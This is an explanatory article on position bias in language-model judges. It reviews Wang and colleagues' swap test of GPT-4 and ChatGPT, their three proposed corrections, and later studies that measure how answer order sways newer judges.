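# Position bias in language-model judges: the study "Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators"

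## How a language model judges two answers, and what happened when they were swapped

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares answers, usually those of other models. Developers use these judges to rank chatbots and produce training data for new ones. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Both models often changed their verdict on a pair of answers when the order was reversed.

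Researchers from Peking University, the University of Hong Kong and Tencent put a first version of the paper online in May 2023, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published the final version at its annual meeting in August 2024. The ACL version has eleven authors and three corrections for the bias, up from nine authors and two corrections on the page that accompanies the code, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023).

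### Why developers turned to LLM judges

Most of the open-ended questions people ask chatbots have no single right answer to check against. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so they can score a bad answer above a good one that is worded differently. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, call these metrics ineffective for open-ended questions. They treat human rating as the gold standard but call it "exceptionally slow and costly". Wang and colleagues allowed an annotator three minutes per pair of answers, so one person would need four hours to compare two models on 80 questions, and another four for the next two models.

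The method that Wang and colleagues tested came from the makers of Vicuna-13B, an open-source chatbot. The Vicuna Team (2023) trained it from Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and announced it on 30 March 2023. To evaluate it, the team had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories, including roleplay, coding and Fermi problems (rough estimates of unknown quantities). For each question, they put two chatbots' answers into one prompt and had GPT-4 rate them. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but also reported that GPT-4 could produce "highly consistent ranks". Their post describes one prompt per question and doesn't mention repeating the comparison with the answers swapped.

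In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question in one prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, it sees one answer at a time and gives it a score. Pointwise scoring takes less computation when there are many models, since ten models need ten sets of scores but 45 sets of pairwise comparisons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that LLM judges can prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. This inconsistency rules out using a sorting procedure to skip most of the 45 sets.

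The reason to compare answers in pairs, despite the extra work, is accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that a precise score requires a detailed standard, which is hard to write, whereas judging which of two answers is better is easier and more stable. Zheng and colleagues add that separate scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

Later evidence from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) complicates this. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues recorded the preferences of four open-weight judges, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the pairwise preferences, but only 9% of those that came from scoring each answer separately (pointwise scoring). In another test, both answers followed the same formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave them identical scores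 85% to 93% of the time when scoring each alone, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons. Position bias is an unlikely explanation, because Tripathi and colleagues combined the results of both orders. Seeing two answers side by side seems to push a judge towards finding a difference, whether or not there is one that matters. Pointwise scoring has no answer order to swap, but answers built to fool the judge succeed against it more easily.

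### The Vicuna prompt

The prompt in the 2023 test begins with the question, followed by two answers between markers that label them as the responses of Assistant 1 and Assistant 2. Under the instructions that follow, the judge must rate the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail of the responses, and give each assistant an overall score from 1 to 10. The judge must write only the two scores on the first line of its output, then a full explanation. The prompt ends with a warning to avoid bias and not to let the order of the responses affect the judgment.

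The judge gives each answer its own score, but this is still pairwise comparison because it reads both answers before scoring either. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie. Because a language model writes from left to right and the scores come first, the explanation can only justify scores the judge has already given. One of the three corrections is meant to change this.

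### The swap test

A swap test shows a judge the same two answers in both orders and compares the verdicts. Wang and colleagues ran one on answers to the 80 Vicuna questions. They compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT and with Alpaca-13B, a weaker chatbot from Stanford that is also based on LLaMA, and used both GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges. In one of the four combinations, ChatGPT judged its own answers.

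Their main measure is the conflict rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order changes. Let V(q, a, b) be the judge's verdict on question q when answer a comes first and answer b second. The verdict names a model or a tie, not a position. Over N questions,

conflict rate = (number of questions where V(q, a, b) ≠ V(q, b, a)) / N

A judge that always gave the same verdict on the same two answers, regardless of their order, would have a conflict rate of zero.

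| Judge | Vicuna-13B against | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 (46.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 (5.0%) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 (82.5%) |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |

With GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 41 questions when its answer came first and on 19 when it came second. With ChatGPT as judge, the effect was far larger and ran the other way, with Vicuna winning 2 questions when its answer came first and 66 when it came second. Changing the order was enough to make Vicuna look like the better or the worse model, despite the warning at the end of the prompt.

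The figure "66 of 80" appears twice in these results with different meanings. In the paper's abstract, it counts the questions on which Vicuna beat ChatGPT from second place. In the conflict column, it counts the questions on which the verdict changed. The two sets overlap heavily but cannot be identical, because Vicuna won 2 questions from first place and each of these belongs to only one set. It is among the wins if Vicuna also won it from second place, and among the conflicts otherwise.

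The conflict rate also counts changes that fall short of a full reversal, because it treats a tie as a separate verdict. In the first row, each conflict that changes whether Vicuna wins adds or removes one Vicuna win. The two win totals differ by 22, an even number, so the number of these conflicts must be even. The row has 37 conflicts in total, so at least one must be a switch between a tie and a Vicuna defeat.

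A judge's net position preference is how far its choices lean towards one position over many pairs shown in both orders. A high conflict rate does not by itself show such a preference. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca, Vicuna won 74 questions in each order, yet four verdicts changed. Either Vicuna lost some wins on moving to second place and gained as many on other questions, or the changes were between ties and defeats. Vicuna's win rate, at least, shows no preference for either position. When ChatGPT judged the same two models, Vicuna gained 42 wins by moving to second place and exactly 42 verdicts changed, so every change favoured the answer in second place.

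Zheng and colleagues ran their own swap test in 2023, in which GPT-4 compared pairs of very similar answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%. Its verdicts therefore depended on order in 35% of cases, with a net preference for the first answer of 25 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the questions by the gap between the two scores GPT-4 gave. Conflicts clustered where the gap was 1 point or less and were rare where it was 3 or more. A bonus of about one point for the answer shown first would produce this pattern, because it could overturn a lead of half a point but not a lead of three. It would also explain the Alpaca results, since Vicuna and Alpaca were about 1.5 points apart per question on average in the Vicuna Team's original totals, compared with about 0.7 for Vicuna and ChatGPT. The score gap is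 GPT-4's own estimate, though, and not an independent measure of quality. And when ChatGPT was the judge, it still changed its verdict on more than half of the Alpaca pairs, despite the clear difference between the models.

### What the design leaves open

The test used two judges from a single company and 80 questions that GPT-4 had written, and Vicuna was in both model pairs. The percentages therefore describe these judges on this material in 2023, and even the direction of the bias may differ in other tests. ChatGPT favoured second place under the Vicuna prompt. But Zheng and colleagues, using a different prompt and different answers, found that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, favoured first place in 50% of cases and second place in about 1%.

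The wording of the prompt also had a large effect within the study. Wang and colleagues tried a version in which ChatGPT named the better assistant, or answered "Same", without giving scores. With this prompt, ChatGPT's conflict rate when comparing Vicuna's answers with its own fell from 82.5% to 50.0%.

A more serious gap is that the researchers ran each order once and never repeated an identical prompt. They therefore did not measure repeat consistency, which is how often a judge gives the same verdict on the same prompt, and some of the conflicts may be due to chance. For single runs they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to 0. This setting does not reliably make the output repeatable, though many users expect it to. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, found that ChatGPT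 could return different code for the same request at temperature 0. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran GPT-3.5 Turbo ten times at that setting on eight multiple-choice tasks. Depending on the task, all ten runs agreed on between 63% and 96% of the questions.

Neither of those studies had models judge answers, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) did. It had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that pair. Some of this may be position bias, because the protocol randomised which answer came first. Even so, the figure suggests that chance could account for a conflict rate as low as the 5% that GPT-4 showed on the Alpaca pairs.

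Chance is a poor explanation for the other three rows, because random changes would favour each position about equally often. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna's wins went from 2 to 66 and from 30 to 72. With GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna's wins against ChatGPT went from 41 to 19, a smaller shift but still far more lopsided than 37 random changes would likely produce. These results establish that both judges have a position bias, but the study's design gives no way to tell how many of GPT-4's 37 conflicts came from position and how many from noise.

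The experiment also does not explain why a judge would favour the answer in first or second place. The ACL version lists this as its limitation, stating that the study "did not investigate the underlying causes".

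## The three proposed corrections and how well they worked

Wang and colleagues proposed three corrections that developers can combine. Multiple evidence calibration (MEC) has the judge explain its reasoning before scoring, repeats this several times, and averages the scores. Balanced position calibration (BPC) repeats the process with the answers swapped. Human-in-the-loop calibration (HITLC) sends the pairs with the most divided verdicts to human annotators. All three use the judge's written output, so they don't require retraining or access to the model's internals.

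### Averaging over explanations and orders

Unlike the Vicuna prompt, the MEC prompt asks for the explanation before the scores, so the explanation can affect them. One explanation may include a point that another would omit, so MEC samples k explanations at temperature 1, each with its own pair of scores, and averages the scores. The main experiments used k = 3.

BPC runs the same prompt k more times in the opposite order. Each answer r then has k scores from first place, S(r,1) to S(r,k), and k scores from second place, S′(r,1) to S′(r,k). Its calibrated score (CS) is the mean of all of them:

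CS(r) = [S(r,1) + … + S(r,k) + S′(r,1) + … + S′(r,k)] / 2k

The answer with the higher calibrated score wins.

Suppose a judge adds a constant bonus b to whichever answer comes first. If the answers deserve scores of q₁ and q₂, the judge gives q₁ + b and q₂ in one order, and q₁ and q₂ + b in the other. The averages are q₁ + b/2 and q₂ + b/2, so the gap between them is q₁ − q₂ and the bonus has cancelled. (The scale stops at 10, so the cancellation is incomplete for answers near the top.)

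If a judge gives 9 to the first answer and 7 to the second, whatever they contain, averaging the scores over both orders gives each answer 8, and the result is a tie. This is fairer than a win for either side, but it is not evidence that the answers are equally good, because the judge's scores did not depend on quality.

Zheng and colleagues used a more conservative rule, which counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders and counts any other result as a tie. It differs from BPC when the two orders favor different answers by unequal margins. If answer A wins 9 to 6 from first place and loses 7 to 8 from second, the both-orders rule gives a tie, while BPC gives A the win by 8 to 7.

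Keeping track of how strongly the judge prefers an answer in each order, not just which answer it picks, can improve accuracy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested two ways of combining the orders on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, counting a tie as half a point. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, as the judge, picking a verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders before picking a verdict gave 73.1%. For GPT-4o, a stronger judge, the same change added only 0.3 percentage points.

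The both-orders rule also affects how good a judge looks. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of votes with ties included and 85% without them. However, leaving out ties removed more than a third of the votes, including all those on pairs where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped.

### Choosing which pairs people should judge

HITLC starts from the individual verdicts behind the average. With k = 3 there are six, three from each order, and each is a win, tie or loss for a given answer. Wang and colleagues measure how divided they are with the balanced position diversity entropy (BPDE):

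BPDE = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of the six verdicts equal to v, and the sum runs over win, tie and loss. Six unanimous verdicts have an entropy of 0. A split of 5 to 1 gives 0.45, a split of 3 to 3 gives 0.69, and two of each gives the maximum, 1.10. The 20% of pairs with the highest entropy go to human annotators, whose majority verdict replaces the judge's.

Using both orders helps catch position bias. A judge that always prefers the answer shown first returns three identical verdicts in each order, so the entropy within either order is 0, but the six verdicts together split 3 to 3 between the two answers. With ChatGPT as judge, BPDE picked more useful pairs than an entropy computed from six runs in a single order, and both did better than random selection. No version of the score can identify a pair on which the judge is wrong every time, because identical verdicts have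 an entropy of 0.

### Results against human labels

Zheng and colleagues tried to make GPT-4's verdicts more consistent by adding three example judgments to the prompt. The share of pairs that got the same verdict whichever answer came first rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. However, they cautioned that a consistent judge can still be wrong, and they could not tell whether the examples had introduced new biases.

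Wang and colleagues compared their corrections with human verdicts. Three of the authors independently labelled the 80 pairs of answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, seeing each pair in random order and using the same criteria as the judge. The majority label became the reference.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which a verdict matches that reference. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for matches that would occur by chance:

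κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 kappa | ChatGPT accuracy | ChatGPT kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna prompt | 52.7% | 0.24 | 44.4% | 0.06 |
| Explanation first, one run | 56.5% | 0.29 | 52.6% | 0.23 |
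| MEC, three runs | 58.7% | 0.30 | 53.2% | 0.24 |
| MEC, six runs | 60.9% | 0.33 | 55.6% | 0.27 |
| MEC and BPC, three runs per order | 62.5% | 0.37 | 58.8% | 0.31 |
| MEC, BPC and HITLC (20% to humans) | 73.8% | 0.56 | 71.3% | 0.52 |

ChatGPT's verdicts under the Vicuna prompt were barely better than chance. Putting the explanation before the scores, at no extra cost, produced more than half of its improvement under MEC and BPC. MEC also cut its conflict rate from 82.5% to 35.0%, although this drop reflects both explaining first and averaging three runs. The rate fell much less, from 50.0% to 42.5%, with the prompt that asks only which assistant is better.

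Individual annotators matched the majority verdict 71.7% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.54. This is a generous estimate of human accuracy, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. The majority verdict is also an uncertain reference. The three annotators matched it on 55, 61 and 56 of the 80 questions, for 172 matches in total. If at least two of them agreed on every question, that accounts for 160 matches, and the remaining 12 mean that all three agreed on only 12 questions.

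### How much the corrections added

BPC is most fairly tested against MEC with the same number of runs. For GPT-4, six runs split between the two orders beat six runs in one order by 1.6 percentage points, or about one of the 80 questions. For ChatGPT, the difference was 3.2 points, or between two and three questions. With 80 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 5.5 points. Both judges improved, as the theory predicts, but the experiment is too small to show how much BPC adds to MEC. Even the full gain from MEC and BPC for GPT-4, 9.8 points, is only about eight questions.

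Part of HITLC's accuracy gain is guaranteed, because the 16 pairs sent to humans received the majority label of the three annotators, which is also the reference label. GPT-4 went from 50 correct answers to 59. A random sample of 16 pairs would have included about 6 errors to fix, so BPDE accounts for roughly 3 of the 9 extra correct answers. ChatGPT gained 10, where random selection would have gained about 6.6. BPDE found errors at about one and a half times the rate of random selection, which is useful but much less than the jump in accuracy suggests. On the 64 pairs that the judges decided alone, GPT-4 was right on 43 (67%) and ChatGPT on 41 (64%).

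The claimed saving also rests on an uneven comparison. Wang and colleagues report that HITLC with ChatGPT cost $18.30, or 39% less than the $30 for human annotation. The $30 covers one annotator labeling all 80 pairs at the US minimum wage, while the $18.30 covers three annotators labeling 16 pairs, plus 34 cents for ChatGPT. Three annotators labeling all 80 pairs would cost $90. One annotator could label the 16 pairs for $6, but those labels would no longer automatically match the reference. At the average human accuracy, 11 or 12 of them would match, and GPT-4's overall accuracy would be about 68% instead of 73.8%.

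### Whether explaining first reduces position bias

Later studies disagree on this, partly because they measure different things. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B deteriorated by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, held steady or improved. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. On hard chat questions, thinking judges were 5 to 12 percentage points more consistent, depending on the bias tested.

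*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured how much a judge's preference shifts when the order of the answers changes, and found that large shifts were more common when the judge gave an explanation. GPT-4o chose between two RewardBench answers, and the study used its probability for each choice as the strength of its preference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift between orders was about 0.09 with or without an explanation. But the mean squared shift, which gives more weight to large changes, was 0.083 with an explanation and 0.037 without. A mean squared shift of 0.083 is so close to the average shift that nearly every shift must have been close to either 0 or 1. With an explanation, then, most preferences barely changed and a few reversed completely, while without one, the same total was spread over many smaller shifts.

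This fits the way a model writes, because once it has argued for one answer, it is nearly certain of the verdict, even if it started out close to undecided. Averaging over both orders then helps less, because the differences in confidence that would settle a conflict between the two verdicts are gone. MEC may avoid some of this problem by sampling several explanations, which can disagree with one another. The 2025 study used one explanation per order, so it did not test this.

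The results of such comparisons can depend on how researchers read a verdict given without an explanation. Many take it from the probabilities of the first word or symbol the judge would write. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that this method overstated position bias in every condition they tested. Three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and forcing a verdict in those cases returned whichever answer came first. Such an error makes explanations look more helpful than they are, so it cannot account for the more severe reversals that GPT-4o showed when it did explain.

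### Comparing corrections on newer judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies on five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions with human verdicts, the both-orders rule raised agreement with humans by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, the rule lowered accuracy for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

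Soumik concludes that developers should avoid swapping on such pairs, but the scoring made a drop in accuracy almost inevitable. LLMBar has no ties, and a tie counted as an error. The both-orders rule either keeps the original verdict or replaces it with a tie, so it can remove correct verdicts but cannot add any. The judge did not repeat any of the removed correct verdicts when the answers were swapped, so some of the lost accuracy had depended on the order in which the answers happened to appear.

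Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict was safer, because it did not lower any judge's score on either benchmark. It raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar. The best results on MT-Bench came from combining this analysis with a scoring rubric and the both-orders rule, much as Wang and colleagues had combined explanation with swapping. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 63.5% to 71.0% and Claude from 58.0% to 69.5%. Claude also declared fewer ties, 12.5% against 32.8% with the both-orders rule alone, because its verdicts conflicted less often under the fuller prompt. On LLMBar, however, the combination reduced Llama 3.3-70B from 66.5% to 53.5%.

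### Estimating each judge's order effect

When the goal is to rank models, developers can estimate a judge's position bias and subtract it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, did this by adding an order term to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking. Each judge k has a score s for every model it compares and a single order effect b:

log-odds that judge k prefers model i to model j = s(k,i) − s(k,j) ± b(k)

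The sign is plus when model i's answer comes first and minus when it comes second. A positive b means the judge favours whichever answer comes first.

Estimating b does not require showing any pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The log-odds that it prefers the first answer in each comparison sum to 3b, because the model scores cancel.

Averaging verdicts over both orders keeps the better model ahead but shrinks its lead, and a stronger bias shrinks it more. Subtracting b removes the order effect without shrinking the lead. Suppose a judge has b = 2 and two models' scores differ by 1. The judge picks the better model 95% of the time when its answer comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second, which averages to 61%. Without the order effect, it would pick the better model 73% of the time.

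A judge without position bias may still disagree with people, so DIAL's second stage extracts the ranking that the judges share and calibrates it with a small number of human comparisons. In one version, the human data only set the scale of the shared ranking. In another, they can also change the ranking itself, and the method chooses how much weight to give them by estimating how well each setting would predict a human verdict not used in the calibration.

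Cai and colleagues tested this on more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges. When they kept only 5% of the swapped judgments, a method that pooled the verdicts without regard to order became much less accurate, while DIAL stayed stable. On data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous chatbots, DIAL ranked 20 models well with few human labels. A ranking from human votes alone needed 800 labels to produce usable scores in every test.

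The method ranks models but does not determine which of two particular answers is better. It leaves out ties, which made up 7% to 11% of the judgments, and it assumes that a judge's order effect is the same for every pair. The shared ranking also failed a statistical test against human preferences on non-English prompts, but a separate ranking that Cai and colleagues fitted for those prompts passed.

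Fitting a separate order effect for each judge seems necessary. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated order effects for three judges on summaries. It found almost none for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a moderate preference for the second position in GPT-4o-mini, and a very strong one in Claude Haiku 4.5, so a correction tuned to one of these judges would not suit the others.

### Predicting conflicts from one order

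Methods that compare verdicts across orders need at least two judgments per pair. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) asked whether a single judgment could show which pairs need a second one. They recorded the judge's activations (the numbers a model computes internally) just before it wrote its verdict, and trained a linear classifier on them to predict whether swapping the order of the answers would change the verdict.

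The classifiers were tested with four small open-weight judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with known correct answers. Each classifier's score was the chance that it gave a higher risk to a random conflicting pair than to a random stable one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers scored between 0.62 and 0.85, beating a predictor that used the judge's stated confidence, its verdict probabilities, the answer lengths and its first choice. They also worked on MT-Bench without further training, scoring between 0.69 and 0.85.

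Shaik and colleagues also ran the control missing from the 2023 study. Repeating the identical prompt on 100 pairs changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. In this setting, at least, the conflicts came from answer order, not chance. The original verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of stable pairs but on only 47% to 51% of conflicting ones, about the same as a coin toss.

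A developer could use such a classifier to decide which pairs are risky enough to judge in both orders, or to choose pairs for human review without the six runs that BPDE needs. Shaik and colleagues did not test either use or measure how many judgments it would save. The classifier also needs access to the judge model's activations, so it can't be used with judges available only through a company's interface.

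## What later swap tests and theories show about dependence on order

Wang and colleagues ran each order once, so they could not tell how many of the changed verdicts were due to chance. Later researchers tested dozens of newer judges, both repeating the identical prompt and swapping the answers. Their results seem to conflict. On ordinary chatbot answers, swapping the order barely affects some judges released in 2026, but one judge that looks almost unbiased on a standard benchmark changes nearly half its verdicts on another.

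### Separating order from chance

In the 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was more affected by order than GPT-4. On the same pairs of similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 23.8% of the time and favoured whichever answer came first on 75.0% of pairs. These figures, too, reflect chance as well as the effect of order.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in a study also titled *Judging the Judges*, separately measured how consistent a judge's verdicts were when the same prompt was repeated, how consistent they were when the answers were swapped, and which position the judge favored, if any. They collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 judges and concluded that chance did not explain the position bias of capable judges. The size of the bias varied with the judge and the task, and depended strongly on the quality gap between the two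 answers.

If a judge changes 10% of its verdicts when the identical prompt is sent again and 15% when the answers are swapped, only about 5 points are due to order. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call this difference the excess:

excess = conflict rate − (1 − repeat consistency)

The excess can slightly understate the effect of order, because a random change sometimes undoes one that the swap caused.

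In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues sent 439 pairs of answers to seven LLM judges. Each pair came from datasets made for training chatbots and had a preferred and a rejected answer. The prompt told the judges to ignore the order and asked for a short explanation before the verdict. For the five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. For the two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it changed 37 and 21 more.

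Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed about 9% of their verdicts on this kind of material when the identical prompt was sent again. Without this repeat to correct for chance, those changes would also have been counted as effects of order in a swap test.

### Typed decision models

Position bias reappeared in typed decision models, a new type of judge. These models take a question with a fixed set of options and return a probability for each option, without writing any text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them on the same pairs and counted a judge as biased only if its excess was clearly above 5 in 100. By this rule, all eight were biased and none of the 2026 LLM judges were. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, had an excess of 8 in 100, and Tev1 had the highest, at 24.

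These models are very consistent when the order stays the same. Six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts, so almost all their conflicts came from the swap. They are also cheap. The median LLM judge from 2026 cost 37 times as much per judgment. A developer who switches to one of these models to save money may bring back a dependence on order that had nearly disappeared in newer LLM judges, although the saving easily covers the cost of running each comparison in both orders.

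Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the LLM judges. Both modified versions met the threshold for position bias, although the original model did not. The cause could be the fine-tuning, the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way the verdict is read from the model. The experiment did not test these possibilities separately.

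On roughly a fifth of the pairs, swapping the answers moved the median model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict, and conflict rates don't include these shifts.

### Consistent judges that depend on order

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. For each judge, it calculated the share of MT-Bench judgments won by the answer shown first, over both orders, and measured net position preference as the distance of that share from 0.5. The values ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, so even related models could differ greatly. Because the measure is a distance, it does not show which position a judge favoured.

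Qwen 3 8B also had the highest repeat consistency in the study, with individual runs matching its majority verdict 99.5% of the time. Yet swapping the answers changed 18.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 36.7% on the harder JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues warn that developers who check only repeat consistency would rate such a model as highly reliable.

The larger net preferences need some caution. If a judge never declares a tie, its net preference on this scale cannot exceed half its conflict rate, and Qwen 3 8B's 0.192 is about twice that limit. Ties may explain this, since MT-Bench allows them and a judge that declares many would give first place fewer wins without favouring second place. The conflict rates do not have this problem, and with the repeat consistency they are enough to show that Qwen 3 8B depends on order.

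### A benchmark where order matters much more

Claude Opus 4.6 had a net preference of only 0.004 in that study. It did far worse in the test in *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. The median design was about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the text. The judge saw each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to pick the sounder design each time.

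Opus 4.6 was right on about 66% of single presentations, but it was right in both orders only 43% of the time. Random guessing would score 50% and 25%. Opus 5, a later model, was right in both orders 77.9% of the time, and the gap between its two scores was roughly 8 to 10 points, compared with 23 for Opus 4.6.

Ebadian and colleagues generally ran each order once, so some of this gap could be chance. If order made no difference and each verdict were an independent draw, a judge that was right 66% of the time would be right in both orders on about 44% of the pairs (0.66²), and on more if some pairs were easier than others, as they surely are. Chance is therefore not a good explanation for Opus 4.6's 43%. The errors also tended to favor the design shown first, because models that were right in only one order were usually right when the sound design came first.

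The table compares conflict rates for three judges. The figures for Tampered ML follow from the number of pairs each judge got right in exactly one order.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Tampered ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 30.3% |

Scoring each design on its own removes the order effect, but on a sample of 1,000 pairs it lowered every model's accuracy by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 4.6's accuracy fell the least, as expected if order had already lowered it in the pairwise test.

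### Why the same judge looks different

Much of the difference comes from how hard the pairs are for each judge. Opus 4.6 picked the right answer on about 96% of JudgeBench pairs and rarely changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Llama 3.3 70B was right on only 66% and changed 25.3% of its verdicts. JudgeBench is the harder benchmark for most judges, but Opus 4.6 changed more verdicts on MT-Bench, where many answers are about equally good.

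Tampered ML is difficult by design. The two texts in each pair are nearly identical, and Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had solved in both orders. This filter raises conflict rates, so Opus 4.6's rate of 46.9% does not describe how it judges in general. Some pairs may also lack a clear right answer, since a human check found 86% of pairs valid.

The typed decision models give a probability with each verdict, which helps show how difficulty affects whether a verdict changes with the prompt. When Lukassen and colleagues pooled most of their bias tests, including the swap test, 30% of verdicts with an original probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Similarly, GPT-4's conflicting verdicts in 2023 clustered among answers it had scored almost equally.

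The choice of measure matters too, because a judge can have many conflicts and almost no net preference for either position. In the study by Norman and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.4-mini changed 13.7% of its MT-Bench verdicts after a swap but had a net preference of 0.013. Some of those changes were probably chance, since it was one of the less repeatable judges. But *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found that the direction of its bias depends on the material. 97% of its conflicts favoured first place when it judged which of two school texts was easier to understand, and 97% favoured second place when it judged student essays. In a benchmark that mixes such tasks, these opposite preferences could cancel out and make the judge look neutral.

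Neither difficulty nor the choice of measure fully explains the results for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its net preference on MT-Bench was a mild 0.041, but *BayesJudge* found that it strongly favoured second place when comparing summaries. Order affected 908 of its verdicts, probably out of the 1,000 pairs in the study's main experiments. It chose second place both times in 794 of these cases and first place both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 affected verdicts on the same material, so the summaries were not simply too similar to compare. Something about this judge combined with this task or prompt must have produced the effect, which could not have been predicted from the MT-Bench result.

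### Which conflicts matter for a ranking

Brocai and Becker argue that conflict rates give too much weight to the pairs that matter least. Their argument concerns people who use a judge to rank many texts or models, and it starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which DIAL extends with an order term. If the strengths of two items differ by Δ, the probability that the stronger one wins is

P(stronger wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

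When Δ, the gap in strength between two items, is 0.1, the stronger item should win 52% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is almost as likely and is barely evidence against the ranking. When Δ is 3, the stronger item should win 95% of the time, and a verdict for the weaker one is a serious error. A conflict rate counts a changed verdict equally in both cases, although most changes occur on close pairs.

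In a simulation, Brocai and Becker created judges that all agreed with human verdicts on 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Judges with more errors on widely separated pairs produced worse rankings.

Six small judges then compared 200 school texts and 200 student essays that humans had already rated. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most widely separated quarter. Gemma-3-4B kept only 22% of its verdicts overall, and whenever its verdicts conflicted, it had picked the text shown first in both orders. Yet its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78% of its verdicts.

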